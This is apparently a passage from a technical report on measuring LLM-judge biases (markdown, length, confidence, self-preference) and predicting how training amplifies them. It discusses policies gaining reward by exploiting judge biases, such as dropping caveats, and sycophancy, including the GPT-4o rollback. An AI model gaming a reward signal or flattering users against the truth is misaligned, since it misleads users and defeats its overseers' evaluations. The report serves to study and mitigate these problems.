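Soumik ran the judges between April and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced them, but the attempts to reduce their bias are still instructive. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict lowered the markdown bias score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. These were the largest reductions, but most of the bias remained. No strategy reduced length bias for every judge, and step-by-step reasoning moved GPT-4o from near neutral to a score of +0.26 in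 favour of longer answers.

### From a win rate to a bias bonus

To predict what a bias will do in training, the auditor needs it in the same units as the reward. In a matched pair the two answers are equally good, so quality drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula and only the bonus remains. If the answer with the trait wins a share p of the pairs, then p = σ(b), and therefore

b = ln(p / (1 − p))

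Suppose the auditor of the running example takes 1,000 answers without closing summaries, adds a summary to a copy of each, and shows the judge each pair in random order. The judge picks the answer with the summary 620 times. Then b = ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49. The standard error is 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), which is 0.065 here, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.62. With only 100 pairs, it would run from 0.09 to 0.89, and the auditor could not tell a trivial bias from a serious one.

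If the judge also favours whichever answer comes first, the auditor can separate the two effects by recording the win rate for each order. Suppose the answer with the summary wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 53% when it comes second. In log-odds, these are 0.85 and 0.12. Their average, 0.48, is the bonus for the summary, and half their difference, 0.36, is the bonus for coming first.

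The estimate of b depends on how ties are counted. In Soumik's 30 pairs, Llama 3.3 70B chose markdown in 22 and prose in one, and declared the other seven ties. Leaving out the ties gives b = ln(22/1) ≈ 3.1, while counting each tie as half a win for both sides gives 1.7. The right choice depends on the training loop. If it discards tied pairs, the policy learns only from the others, so the higher figure applies. Neither figure is precise, because both depend heavily on a single verdict for prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown in 29 of 30 pairs, which is compatible with any b from about 1.6 to 7.

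People may also slightly prefer markdown, and an auditor who considers that preference legitimate should subtract it from the judge's. The two people in Soumik's study chose markdown in 34 of 60 verdicts, which corresponds to b ≈ 0.27. GPT-4o's b, excluding ties, is 0.29, almost the same as theirs. Claude Sonnet 4's is 1.6, about 1.3 higher.

The difference between a reward model's scores for the two versions is already in log-odds units if developers trained the model with the Bradley–Terry formula. If a judge gives marks out of ten, the auditor can convert them by checking how often an answer that scores one mark higher wins a direct comparison. If it wins 70% of the time, one mark equals about 0.85 log-odds units.

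For all of these estimates, the pairs should come from the same mix of prompts as the training data, because a single average can hide a strong preference in mathematics and none in fiction. The answers in each pair should also differ only in the trait being measured. Adding a closing summary makes an answer longer, so the 0.49 may be partly a bonus for length. The auditor could check this by making another copy with equally long padding elsewhere, such as a restatement of the question at the start, and measuring its bonus too.

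### When the worse answer has the trait

A judge that favors a trait when two answers are equally good might still choose correctly when one is clearly better. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench to test this for 12 biases. They started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. For biases of style, a language model rewrote both answers so that the worse one had the trait and the better one didn't, and a stronger model checked that the better answer was still better. For answer order, they moved the better answer from first place to second. They then counted how many of a judge's initially correct verdicts became wrong.

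| Judge | Length | Overconfident tone | Answer order | Accuracy before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 6% | 10% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 12% | 8% | 83% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 9% | 25% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 35% | 53% | 69% |
| Auto-J 13B | 74% | 46% | 16% | 66% |
| Prometheus 7B | 51% | 68% | 31% | 66% |

Auto-J and Prometheus, two models trained specifically to evaluate answers, did worse than most of the general-purpose models. Prometheus changed more than two thirds of its correct verdicts when the worse answer sounded more confident. A policy trained with Prometheus as the judge could gain reward by dropping caveats, whether or not its answers were correct.

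The percentages are low partly because the verdicts are unsteady. Over all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell by about 22 points. The net change is a better measure of bias because random reversals go both ways.

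These percentages don't convert directly into b, because a trait's effect on them depends on the difference in quality between the two answers, which varies from pair to pair. If the better answer leads by 1 log-odds unit, a bonus of 0.5 for the worse one lowers the better answer's chance of winning from 73% to 62%. If it leads by 3, the same bonus lowers it only from 95% to 92%. The benchmark is useful for choosing between judges and finding traits worth testing, but an auditor still needs matched pairs to estimate b.

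### Telling self-preference from quality

A judge may also favour answers that it wrote itself. Counting how often it picks its own answers is weak evidence of this bias, since those answers may be the best ones. Researchers have tried several ways to separate this bias from real differences in quality.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models favour their own answers. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to each question. The paper compares the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. Both ranks are for the same answer, so differences in answer quality do not affect the comparison. All eight models favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions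 higher than the other seven did. The models did this without being told which answers were theirs, and labelling each answer with the name of the model that wrote it slightly weakened the effect.

This method does not control for shared mistakes. A model that gets a question wrong may be unable to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that the judge had answered worse than a competitor. It compared how strongly the judge favoured its own inferior answer and an equally inferior one from another model. On one reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35% chance of beating a correct one, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across 16 models and nine datasets, judges' uncertainty about which answer was better accounted for about 90%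 of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. These models were older than those in the medical study, but the figure of 1.22 positions would probably shrink too under this control.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead used pairs of answers that two other models had scored as equal in quality. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a difference of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers less often than its baseline, 19% against 42%. Of the 20 models tested, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers and three were close to neutral.

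Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to also remove the judge's general style preferences. It probably removes only the judge's readiness to give a firm verdict, since either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one. A judge that likes short answers and writes short answers would still seem to favour itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews this dispute and suggests that most reported self-preference may come from measurement problems, while the cause of the rest is unsettled.

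In many training loops, both answers in a pair come from the same policy, so a bonus for authorship alone cancels, just as severity does. A preference for familiar wording doesn't cancel, because one answer may be closer to the judge's own style than the other. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which language-model judges rated highly predictable text more favourably than people did. Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests for this using panels in which no judge scores its own answers. If the loop compares answers from several models, the auditor should test whether the judge favours its own answers and whether it favours those from its model family.

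Judging each criterion separately also helps reduce self-preference, as it did the halo effect. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria and took the majority, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased self-preference.

### Why agreement with humans can hide a bias

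Developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with people. JudgeBiasBench tests two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B that both agreed with people on 83% of the original pairs. One model changed 11% of its correct verdicts and the other changed 23% when the worse answer gained an irrelevant trait or the better answer gained an irrelevant mention of gender or race.

A judge's agreement with people can improve while a bias gets worse. Soumik's most successful strategy, which combined a scoring guide, step-by-step reasoning and both answer orders, raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58% to 69.5%. Meanwhile, the model's markdown score rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its slight preference for shorter answers became a slight preference for longer ones.

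An overall figure can also hide where a judge goes wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open models rate 1,600 news summaries that people had already rated. The models' and people's estimates of quality correlated at .37. To find the hard cases, the researchers fitted a Rasch model to each group's ratings and looked for large residuals. The groups hardly agreed on which cases were hard (r = .145). The models had particular trouble with factual consistency, and people with coherence. With only the larger models and the expert raters, the rank correlation for quality rose to .69, but the one for hard cases was only .09.

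The running example shows why a bias towards a trait is so hard to detect from overall agreement. In every pair, one answer is better by 1 log-odds unit, and summaries are unrelated to quality. A person and an unbiased judge each pick the better answer 73% of the time, and they agree on 60.7% of pairs. A biased judge adds a bonus of 0.5 log-odds units to answers with summaries. In 32% of pairs, exactly one answer has a summary. The bonus raises agreement to 64.7% when that answer is the better one and lowers it to 55.7% when it is the worse one. These effects almost cancel, so overall agreement drops only to 60.5%. An auditor would need several hundred thousand human comparisons to detect that drop reliably, but could measure the bonus with 1,000 matched pairs. The effects don't cancel in training, because the bonus pushes the policy towards summaries in both kinds of pair.

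If the people like summaries as much as the biased judge does, that judge agrees with them on 61.0% of pairs and the unbiased judge on 60.5%. A developer who chooses the judge with the higher agreement rate will therefore choose the biased one.

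## Working out which biases one round of training will strengthen

An audit may find several errors in the same judge, such as severity, halo and a preference for closing summaries. An error changes the policy only if it can raise one answer to a prompt above another. For errors that can, the auditor can estimate how far one round of training will push the policy.

### Errors that cancel

A judge's constant severity cancels when it compares two answers to the same prompt. Louis Thurstone, who worked out the theory of paired comparison in the 1920s, noticed that a person in a generous mood thinks a little better of both handwriting samples in a pair. Andrich showed in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978) that this effect cancels out in the comparison.

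British exam researchers have relied on this property. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, describes studies in which judges compared scripts from different exam boards, so each judge's absolute standard didn't matter. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, give a similar reason for using comparisons, which is that people interpret the points on an absolute scale differently.

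A training loop can get the same benefit from separate scores if it centres them within each prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the rest of its group. If a judge takes two points off every answer, the rewards stay the same. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes a reward for models that plan solutions to problems, similarly proves that a judge score which is the same for every answer in a group adds nothing to their ranking.

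Comparing two answers to one prompt cancels out some of a judge's skill along with its severity. A judge can agree well with people overall because it recognises which prompts usually get poor answers, yet be bad at choosing between two answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns about this problem in systems that pick the best of several answers. It suggests by analogy that the problem would also slow preference training, but does not test this.

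A judge's bonus for a trait still affects a comparison when only one answer has the trait. Andrich mentions such preferences for particular objects but considers them less likely when people compare test items. They are common when language models compare answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, which covers four families of open models, judges that compared answers directly favoured those from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

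### When severity matters again

A judge's severity does matter if the loop keeps only answers that pass a fixed threshold and trains the policy to imitate them. Sunkavalli used one trained rater's marks as the standard for a set of English essays with a pass mark of 4 out of 6. The median judge failed 66% of all the essays when this rater had passed them, while the other trained rater did so for 4%.

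A severe judge can also strengthen a bias more than a lenient one, because the same bonus makes more difference when few answers pass. Suppose all answers are equally good, 20% have a closing summary, and the judge gives summaries the bonus of 0.5 log-odds units from the running example. A lenient judge might pass 88% of answers without a summary and 92% of those with one, so summaries appear in 20.8% of the answers the loop keeps. A judge that is four log-odds units more severe passes 12% of answers without a summary and 18% of those with one, so summaries appear in 27.7% of the answers kept.

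A judge's severity also matters when developers pool scores from different rounds or versions of the judge. Suppose they pair a round-one answer with a round-two answer using the score each received at the time. If the judge has since become stricter, as one model in Sunkavalli's study did after an update, the older answer tends to win even if it is no better. The policy then learns to avoid whatever has become more common since round one, including real improvements. Rescoring both answers with the same version of the judge prevents this.

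### How halo multiplies a quality's weight

Suppose a judge scores five criteria, including fluency and accuracy, and the loop adds the scores together. An extra point of fluency should add one point to the total. But if it also leads the judge to add 0.5 to each of the five scores, the total rises by 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5. An extra point of accuracy adds only 1. The policy can therefore give up three points of accuracy for one point of fluency and still raise its total score.

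Averaging the five scores instead of adding them leaves this ratio unchanged. Scoring each criterion in a separate call should help, but if it halved the spillover to 0.25, a point of fluency would still be worth 2.25. The halo effect cancels out only when the impression comes from something the two answers share, such as an interesting question.

### How far one round moves a trait

From the e^(ηr) reweighting of an ideal round, Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula for how much any behaviour changes. Let g be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for an answer without it. For a single prompt,

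new share − old share = Cov(g, e^(ηr)) / Z

The covariance and Z, the average of e^(ηr), are both computed over the reference model's answers. After the round, the share of answers with the trait is the average of g × e^(ηr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old share, which is the average of g, leaves the covariance divided by Z. The trait therefore spreads if answers that have it have a larger e^(ηr) on average than answers that don't.

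For a trait that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

new share − old share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the old share, m₁ is the average of e^(ηr) among answers with the trait, and m₀ is the average among answers without it. If η is small, e^(ηr) is close to 1 + ηr, and the change is roughly η × p(1 − p) × (the difference in average reward between the two groups). Shapira and colleagues call this difference the *mean reward gap*. Under weak optimisation, a trait spreads if its gap is positive.

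In the running example, p = 0.2, b = 0.5 and η = 1. Assume for now that answers with and without summaries are equally good. Every answer with a summary then gets an extra factor of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, and the new share is

0.2 × 1.65 / (0.2 × 1.65 + 0.8) ≈ 29.2%

The small-η approximation gives 28%, which is close enough for a rough check. One round adds exactly η × b to the log-odds of the trait. The table shows the results of this rule for other starting points, with b kept at 0.5.

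| Share before the round | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 24.3% | 29.2% | 40.5% |
| 50% | 56.2% | 62.2% | 73.1% |
| 95% | 96.1% | 96.9% | 98.1% |

The trait gains the most percentage points when it is neither rare nor nearly universal. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling η. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that two reward models can therefore rank every answer identically and still produce different policies, if one spreads its scores more widely.

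### What the 29.2% assumes

The calculation assumes that quality is unrelated to the trait. If answers with summaries were worse by 0.5 units on average, with the same spread of quality, the bonus would offset this and the share would stay at 20%. An auditor who looked only at the share would see no change, but an unbiased judge would have cut it to 13.2%. If answers with summaries were better by 0.5, the share would rise to 40.5%, compared with 29.2% under an unbiased judge. The auditor therefore needs to measure both b, using matched pairs, and the whole reward gap, including real differences in quality, using the judge's scores on the policy's own answers.

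The example also assumes that every prompt has a 20% chance of getting a summary. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the overall share isn't enough to predict the change. If half the prompts had a 40% chance and the other half had none, the share would rise only to 26.2%. If the policy always summarised its answers to a fifth of the prompts and never summarised the rest, the share wouldn't change, because two answers to the same prompt would never differ in whether they had a summary.

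Strong optimisation can move a trait's share in the opposite direction to the one the mean reward gap predicts. Suppose every answer with the trait has a reward of 1, while 95% of the others have a reward of 0 and 5% have a reward of 5. The average reward is higher with the trait (1) than without it (0.25). With η = 0.5, the trait's share rises slightly, from 20% to 20.9%. With η = 1, the share falls to 7.5%, because the few answers with a reward of 5 dominate the average of e^(ηr). Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible. A trait with a lower average reward can also gain share, so an auditor who expects strong optimisation should look at the highest-scoring answers as well as the averages.

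This calculation assumes an ideal update on the exact reward. Real training uses a limited model and a limited number of comparisons and steps, so the predicted direction is more reliable than the exact figure of 29.2%.

### Best-of-N and tied answers

Some developers use the reward in a simpler way. They sample N answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score, which is known as *best-of-N*. For this method, Shapira and colleagues derive

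new share − old share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the fraction of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Raising N has much the same effect as raising η, since it gives more weight to the top of the ranking. If quality varies normally with a standard deviation of one unit, best-of-4 raises the share of summaries in the running example from 20% to about 29%, almost the same as one round with η = 1.

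If the four answers are equally good, however, an answer with a summary wins whenever at least one of them has a summary, which happens 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time. The size of the bonus no longer matters, so 0.05 would have the same effect as 0.5.

Pairwise judging has the same problem if the judge answers without randomness. Suppose the judge's bonus for summaries is only 0.05. A judge that chooses with Bradley–Terry randomness picks the answer with the summary in 51% of the mixed pairs that are tied on quality, while one that always gives its most probable verdict picks it in all of them. Suppose also that 30% of mixed pairs are tied, and that in the rest the better answer wins and has the summary half the time. The judge without randomness then picks the answer with the summary in 65% of all mixed pairs. A reward model trained on these choices would learn a bonus of about 0.6, which is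 larger than the 0.5 in the running example.

GRPO can do something similar, because its usual version divides each centred score by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight equally good answers have a summary and the judge gives them a bonus for it, those two end up with a score of +1.73 and the other six with −0.58, whether the bonus is 0.05 or 0.5.

Coarse marks can protect against a judge's slight bias, because a bonus too small to change an answer's mark leaves the answers tied. Such ties are common. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that language-model judges' ratings bunch near the top of the scale. But the policy also learns little about quality from tied answers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the example of eight answers, six scoring 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0, where 15 of the 28 possible pairs are ties. If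 developers force the judge to choose between tied answers that are equally good, it can only choose on irrelevant traits.

### Traits that the policy never produces

Training against a judge that favours limericks won't change how often the policy writes them if it never does (p = 0) or always does (p = 1). The same applies to other behaviour on which the policy is already settled. Shapira and colleagues note that when a model is confident of a fact whatever the user believes, its answers have almost no variation that a preference for agreement could reinforce.

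The effect of a round also depends on which answers are sampled from the policy. If one answer in 100,000 has the trait, a batch of 20,000 answers has an 82% chance of containing none, in which case the judge cannot reward it. An auditor can therefore rank biases by both b and p(1 − p), measured on the policy's own answers, and give low priority to those the policy almost never expresses. This ranking applies only to the coming round, because other changes in training can introduce a trait that was absent before, and DPO can move probability towards answers that were not in the sample.

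### Where the reward gap comes from

A reward model learns its preferences from recorded choices, so a gap in its rewards should be traceable to the people or models that made those choices. Shapira and colleagues do this with mixed pairs. For each one, they take the log-odds that the answer with the trait wins, and then average over all mixed pairs:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that the judge prefers the answer with the trait. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the judge's choices correctly and there is enough data, B equals the mean reward gap. In the running example, with quality unrelated to summaries, B = 0.5.

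The average has to be over log-odds because win rates can mislead. Suppose 85% of the answers that agree with a user beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 15% are so bad that they win 5% of the time. Agreement wins 52% of comparisons, but its average log-odds, B, is about −0.10, so weak optimisation would reduce agreement. Win rates can also understate a bias. If the answer with the summary is better by one unit in half of the mixed pairs and worse by one unit in the other half, a bonus of 0.5 makes it win 59.8% of the time. Converting that rate to log-odds gives 0.40 instead of 0.5.

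The Bradley–Terry model never fits perfectly, but Shapira and colleagues bound how far the misfit can reduce the reward gap. If the model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs are off by 0.02 on average, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the reward gap can be smaller than B by at most 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22. A B of 0.5 would still guarantee a positive gap. With a larger error or more one-sided choices, the possible shortfall soon exceeds B, and a positive gap is no longer guaranteed.

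Even a small shift in raters' preferences can affect the policy. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions may make raters favour emotionally validating answers. They have no measurements of this, but they work through a hypothetical case in which 20% of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points. Across all labels, the chance rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% adds ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12 to the reward gap. If 20% of answers were validating before training, 22% would be after a round with η = 1, and 31% after one with η = 5.

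### Testing the prediction on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement over accuracy. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

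On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. The rate was similar for all three reward models, so larger models did no better within this range. It was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. Some of the gap may be a preference for style, because the instructions could also have made supportive answers warmer, more confident or different in length, and the experiment didn't control for this.

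In the second test, Shapira and colleagues checked whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, sampled answers from a different model, and used best-of-N to pick the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction.

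This supports the theory, although the test was not very hard. The same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, so the test mainly checked whether a gap measured on one model's instructed answers would carry over to another model's ordinary ones, which it did. Evidence from actual training is thinner, since it comes from a single pair of models. A version of the second model trained with PPO was more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts than the version it started from.

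The formula suggests one possible reason for the PPO result, which is surprising at first because the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. If the policy already corrects the user nearly every time on those prompts, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is little room to improve, while the remaining prompts can still get much worse. The number of prompts with a positive gap is therefore not enough to predict whether sycophancy will rise overall.

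### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

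According to OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training combined several reward signals with different weights, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

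The mean-gap condition would predict this, because the gap of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gaps. Suppose the primary signal favours correction by 0.3 units and user feedback favours agreement by 0.5. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined gap is −0.14, and weak optimisation reduces sycophancy. Changing only the weights, to 60% and 40%, makes the gap +0.02, and sycophancy starts to grow. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights or gaps.

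Thumbs ratings may be especially likely to reward sycophancy because users rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may believe the mistake it contains. They have not tested this, and the GPT-4o update can't settle it because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI describes its explanation of the update as an early assessment, and says each change had looked beneficial individually.

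OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the formal evaluations for release measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to trials in which a small number of users seemed to like the new model than to the testers' concerns. Those trials relied partly on thumbs ratings and on users' choices between answers. If users' preference for agreement helped cause the problem, it would also have made the updated model look better in the trials.

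## Working out how a bias grows over many rounds

After one round, the policy in the running example writes closing summaries in 29.2% of its answers, up from 20%. The second round may raise that share again or leave it unchanged, depending on which model the penalty uses as its reference.

The calculations below are illustrative and rest on the same assumptions as the 29.2%, including an ideal update in every round.

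### When the reference moves

In iterative DPO, developers typically make each trained policy the reference model for the next round, as *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes. Each round then reweights the previous round's result by e^(η r(y)), so the factors multiply. After T rounds,

π_T(y) = π₀(y) × e^(Tη r(y)) / Z

Five rounds of strength 1 therefore produce the same policy as one round of strength 5. Each round adds ηb to the log-odds of the trait:

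ln(p_T / (1 − p_T)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + Tηb

With p₀ = 0.2, b = 0.5 and η = 1, the log-odds start at −1.39 and rise by 0.5 a round.

| Round | Log-odds | Share, moving reference | Share, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | −0.89 | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| 2 | −0.39 | 40.5% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 52.8% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 64.9% | 29.2% |
| 5 | 1.11 | 75.3% | 29.2% |

The judge's preference never changes, but the share gains 9 percentage points in the first round, 12 in the third and 10 in the fifth. An auditor who plots the share may therefore think that the bias is accelerating and then fading. The log-odds are easier to interpret because they rise by the same amount each round.

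The size of b affects how soon a trait takes over, but not whether it does. A bonus of 0.5 takes nine rounds to bring the share above 95%, and 0.05 takes 87. Small biases can still add up within a realistic number of rounds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk considered a hypothetical strain on raters that added 0.12 to the reward gap. Over five rounds with a moving reference, it would raise validating answers from 20% to 31%.

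The penalty does little to prevent this, because each round penalizes the policy only for moving away from the previous round's policy. If we consider only whether an answer has a summary, the KL divergence between one policy and the next is 0.02 to 0.03 in every round, so a log of the penalty would look steady. The five figures add up to 0.14, but the KL divergence between the final policy and the original model is 0.71.

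### When the reference stays fixed

If each round instead penalises departures from the original model, all rounds have the same objective and therefore the same exact optimum. Resuming training from the latest policy makes no difference, because that optimum does not depend on where training starts. The share stays at 29.2% no matter how many rounds are run.

In the second round, 41% of pairs are mixed, up from 32%, so the judge applies its bonus more often. This helps a reward model estimate the bonus more precisely but doesn't make the bonus larger.

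Following the policy during training also shows why growth stops. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which analyses reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, shows that a penalty towards a fixed reference pulls the log-odds back in proportion to how far they have moved. In this report's notation, the pull is (1/η) × (current log-odds − reference log-odds). If the reward pushes the log-odds up at a constant rate b, the push and pull balance when the log-odds have moved by ηb, which is again 0.5.

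Real rounds often stop before they reach the optimum, so the share can keep rising for a while even with a fixed reference. If each round covers half of the remaining distance in log-odds, the share rises from 20% to 24.3%, 26.7% and then 27.9%, approaching 29.2%. Growth in the first two or three rounds is therefore weak evidence of compounding. A better test is whether the log-odds rise as much in later rounds as in earlier ones.

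Both cases follow from a general rule in which the strength η and the bonus b can differ between rounds. With a moving reference, the total change in log-odds is the sum of every round's push, η₁b₁ + η₂b₂ + … + η_T b_T. With a fixed reference, it is only the latest round's push, η_T b_T. A trait can therefore keep growing under a fixed reference only if developers raise the strength or the judge changes. Raising η from 1 to 5 in steps of one would reproduce the table's moving-reference column.

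Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, where they used DPO to train models to prefer their own outputs. Traits reliably grew when each cycle continued from the last model, but mostly did not when each cycle restarted from the original.

Developers can also split the penalty between the two references. If a fraction w applies to the last policy and the rest to the original model, the total push approaches ηb / (1 − w) instead of growing without limit. The share of summaries levels off at 40.5% with w = 0.5 and at 75.3% with w = 0.8. Even a small penalty for moving away from the original model eventually stops the growth, though perhaps too late to be useful.

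### Noise adds up more slowly than bias

A moving reference also accumulates the judge's random errors, but these partly cancel. Suppose developers fit a new reward model each round, and each one misjudges summaries by about 0.5 log-odds units in a random direction. If the errors are independent, their sum after five rounds has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √5 ≈ 1.1, while a constant bias of 0.5 adds up to 2.5. After 20 rounds the figures are 2.2 and 10.

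Noise of this size can still do harm in a single run. If summaries start in 20% of answers, about two thirds of such runs would end with them in between 8% and 43%. But a real quality difference of one unit per round adds up to 5 over the same five rounds, so the noise shrinks relative to quality as training continues. The bias stays half the size of the quality difference however long training goes on.

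*Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) has a similar result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the previous policy. The distance from the best possible policy depends on the average of all past errors, so a constant error remains while independent errors average out towards zero.

The errors cancel this way only if they are close to independent. *StaQ* (2025) points out that successive rounds of deep reinforcement learning often reuse the same network and overlapping data, so their errors are correlated. If the errors in any two rounds of the example had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation after five rounds would be 1.9 instead of 1.1. With a frozen reward model the correlation is 1, so a chance error in fitting that model repeats in every round and builds up exactly as a bias would, even if the people who supplied the labels had no preference.

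Sampling error is usually much smaller than 0.5. With the 3,200 mixed pairs of the running example, a reward model can estimate the bonus with a standard error of about 0.04. Over five rounds of fresh labels, the accumulated error grows to about 0.08. Even a bias of 0.05 per round would add up to 0.25, well above that error.

### A judge that drifts

Drift in a judge's general severity still cancels within each pair, but drift in the bonus it gives a trait does not. The effect of a drifting bonus depends on whether it tends to move in one direction.

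Suppose the bonus rises by 0.1 each round, from 0.5 to 0.9. With a moving reference, the five bonuses add up to 3.5 and the share reaches 89%, compared with 75% with a constant bonus. With a fixed reference, only the latest bonus counts, and the share reaches 38%.

Now suppose the bonus follows the chain model of rater drift, changing by about 0.1 each round with equal chances of rising or falling. The expected total is still 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.55. Totals within one standard deviation of 2.5 give a final share of roughly 64% to 84%. If the bonus instead varied independently around 0.5 in each round, the standard deviation would be only 0.22. Changes in the chain model affect the total more because they persist. If the bonus rises after round one, it stays higher in all four remaining rounds unless a later change reverses it.

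This kind of drift is reversible with a fixed reference. If the judge's bonus returns to 0.5, the optimum returns to 29.2%. With a moving reference, the policy keeps what it learned while the bonus was high, and only a judge that prefers answers without summaries would bring the share of answers with summaries back down.

### When the policy shapes its own judge

In a self-rewarding loop, the policy that has learned to write summaries also judges the next round, and its bonus for summaries may grow. The simplest model has the bonus grow by a constant proportion each round. At 20%, it goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.72, 0.86 and 1.04. The five bonuses add up to 3.7, and the share of summaries rises to 42.9%, 60.7%, 78.5% and 91.2% in rounds two to five. Even with a fixed reference, the share would reach 41% by round five, because the bonus still grows.

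The 20% growth rate is an assumption, and it couldn't hold indefinitely. An auditor could replace it with a measured rate by repeating the matched-pair test after every round, but this would take more data than finding the bias. Reliably detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 would require about 7,000 new pairs in each round.

People can counteract the feedback by correcting the judge between rounds. Suppose they remove a share c of its bonus each time, perhaps by adding their own comparisons to its training data. Each round then multiplies the bonus by 1.2 × (1 − c), so the bonus shrinks when c is more than one sixth.

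| Share of bias removed each round | Bonus in round 5 | Share of summaries after 5 rounds | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 91% | 100% |
| One tenth | 0.68 | 82% | 100% |
| One sixth | 0.50 | 75% | 100% |
| One third | 0.20 | 57% | 75% |
| One half | 0.06 | 44% | 47% |

Removing exactly one sixth of the bias each round stops the bonus from growing, but the trait keeps growing because the judge still adds 0.5 every round. Removing more shrinks the bonus towards zero, and the share of summaries levels off. Even removing half leaves the policy writing more than twice as many summaries as it did at the start, because correcting the judge doesn't undo what the policy has already learned.

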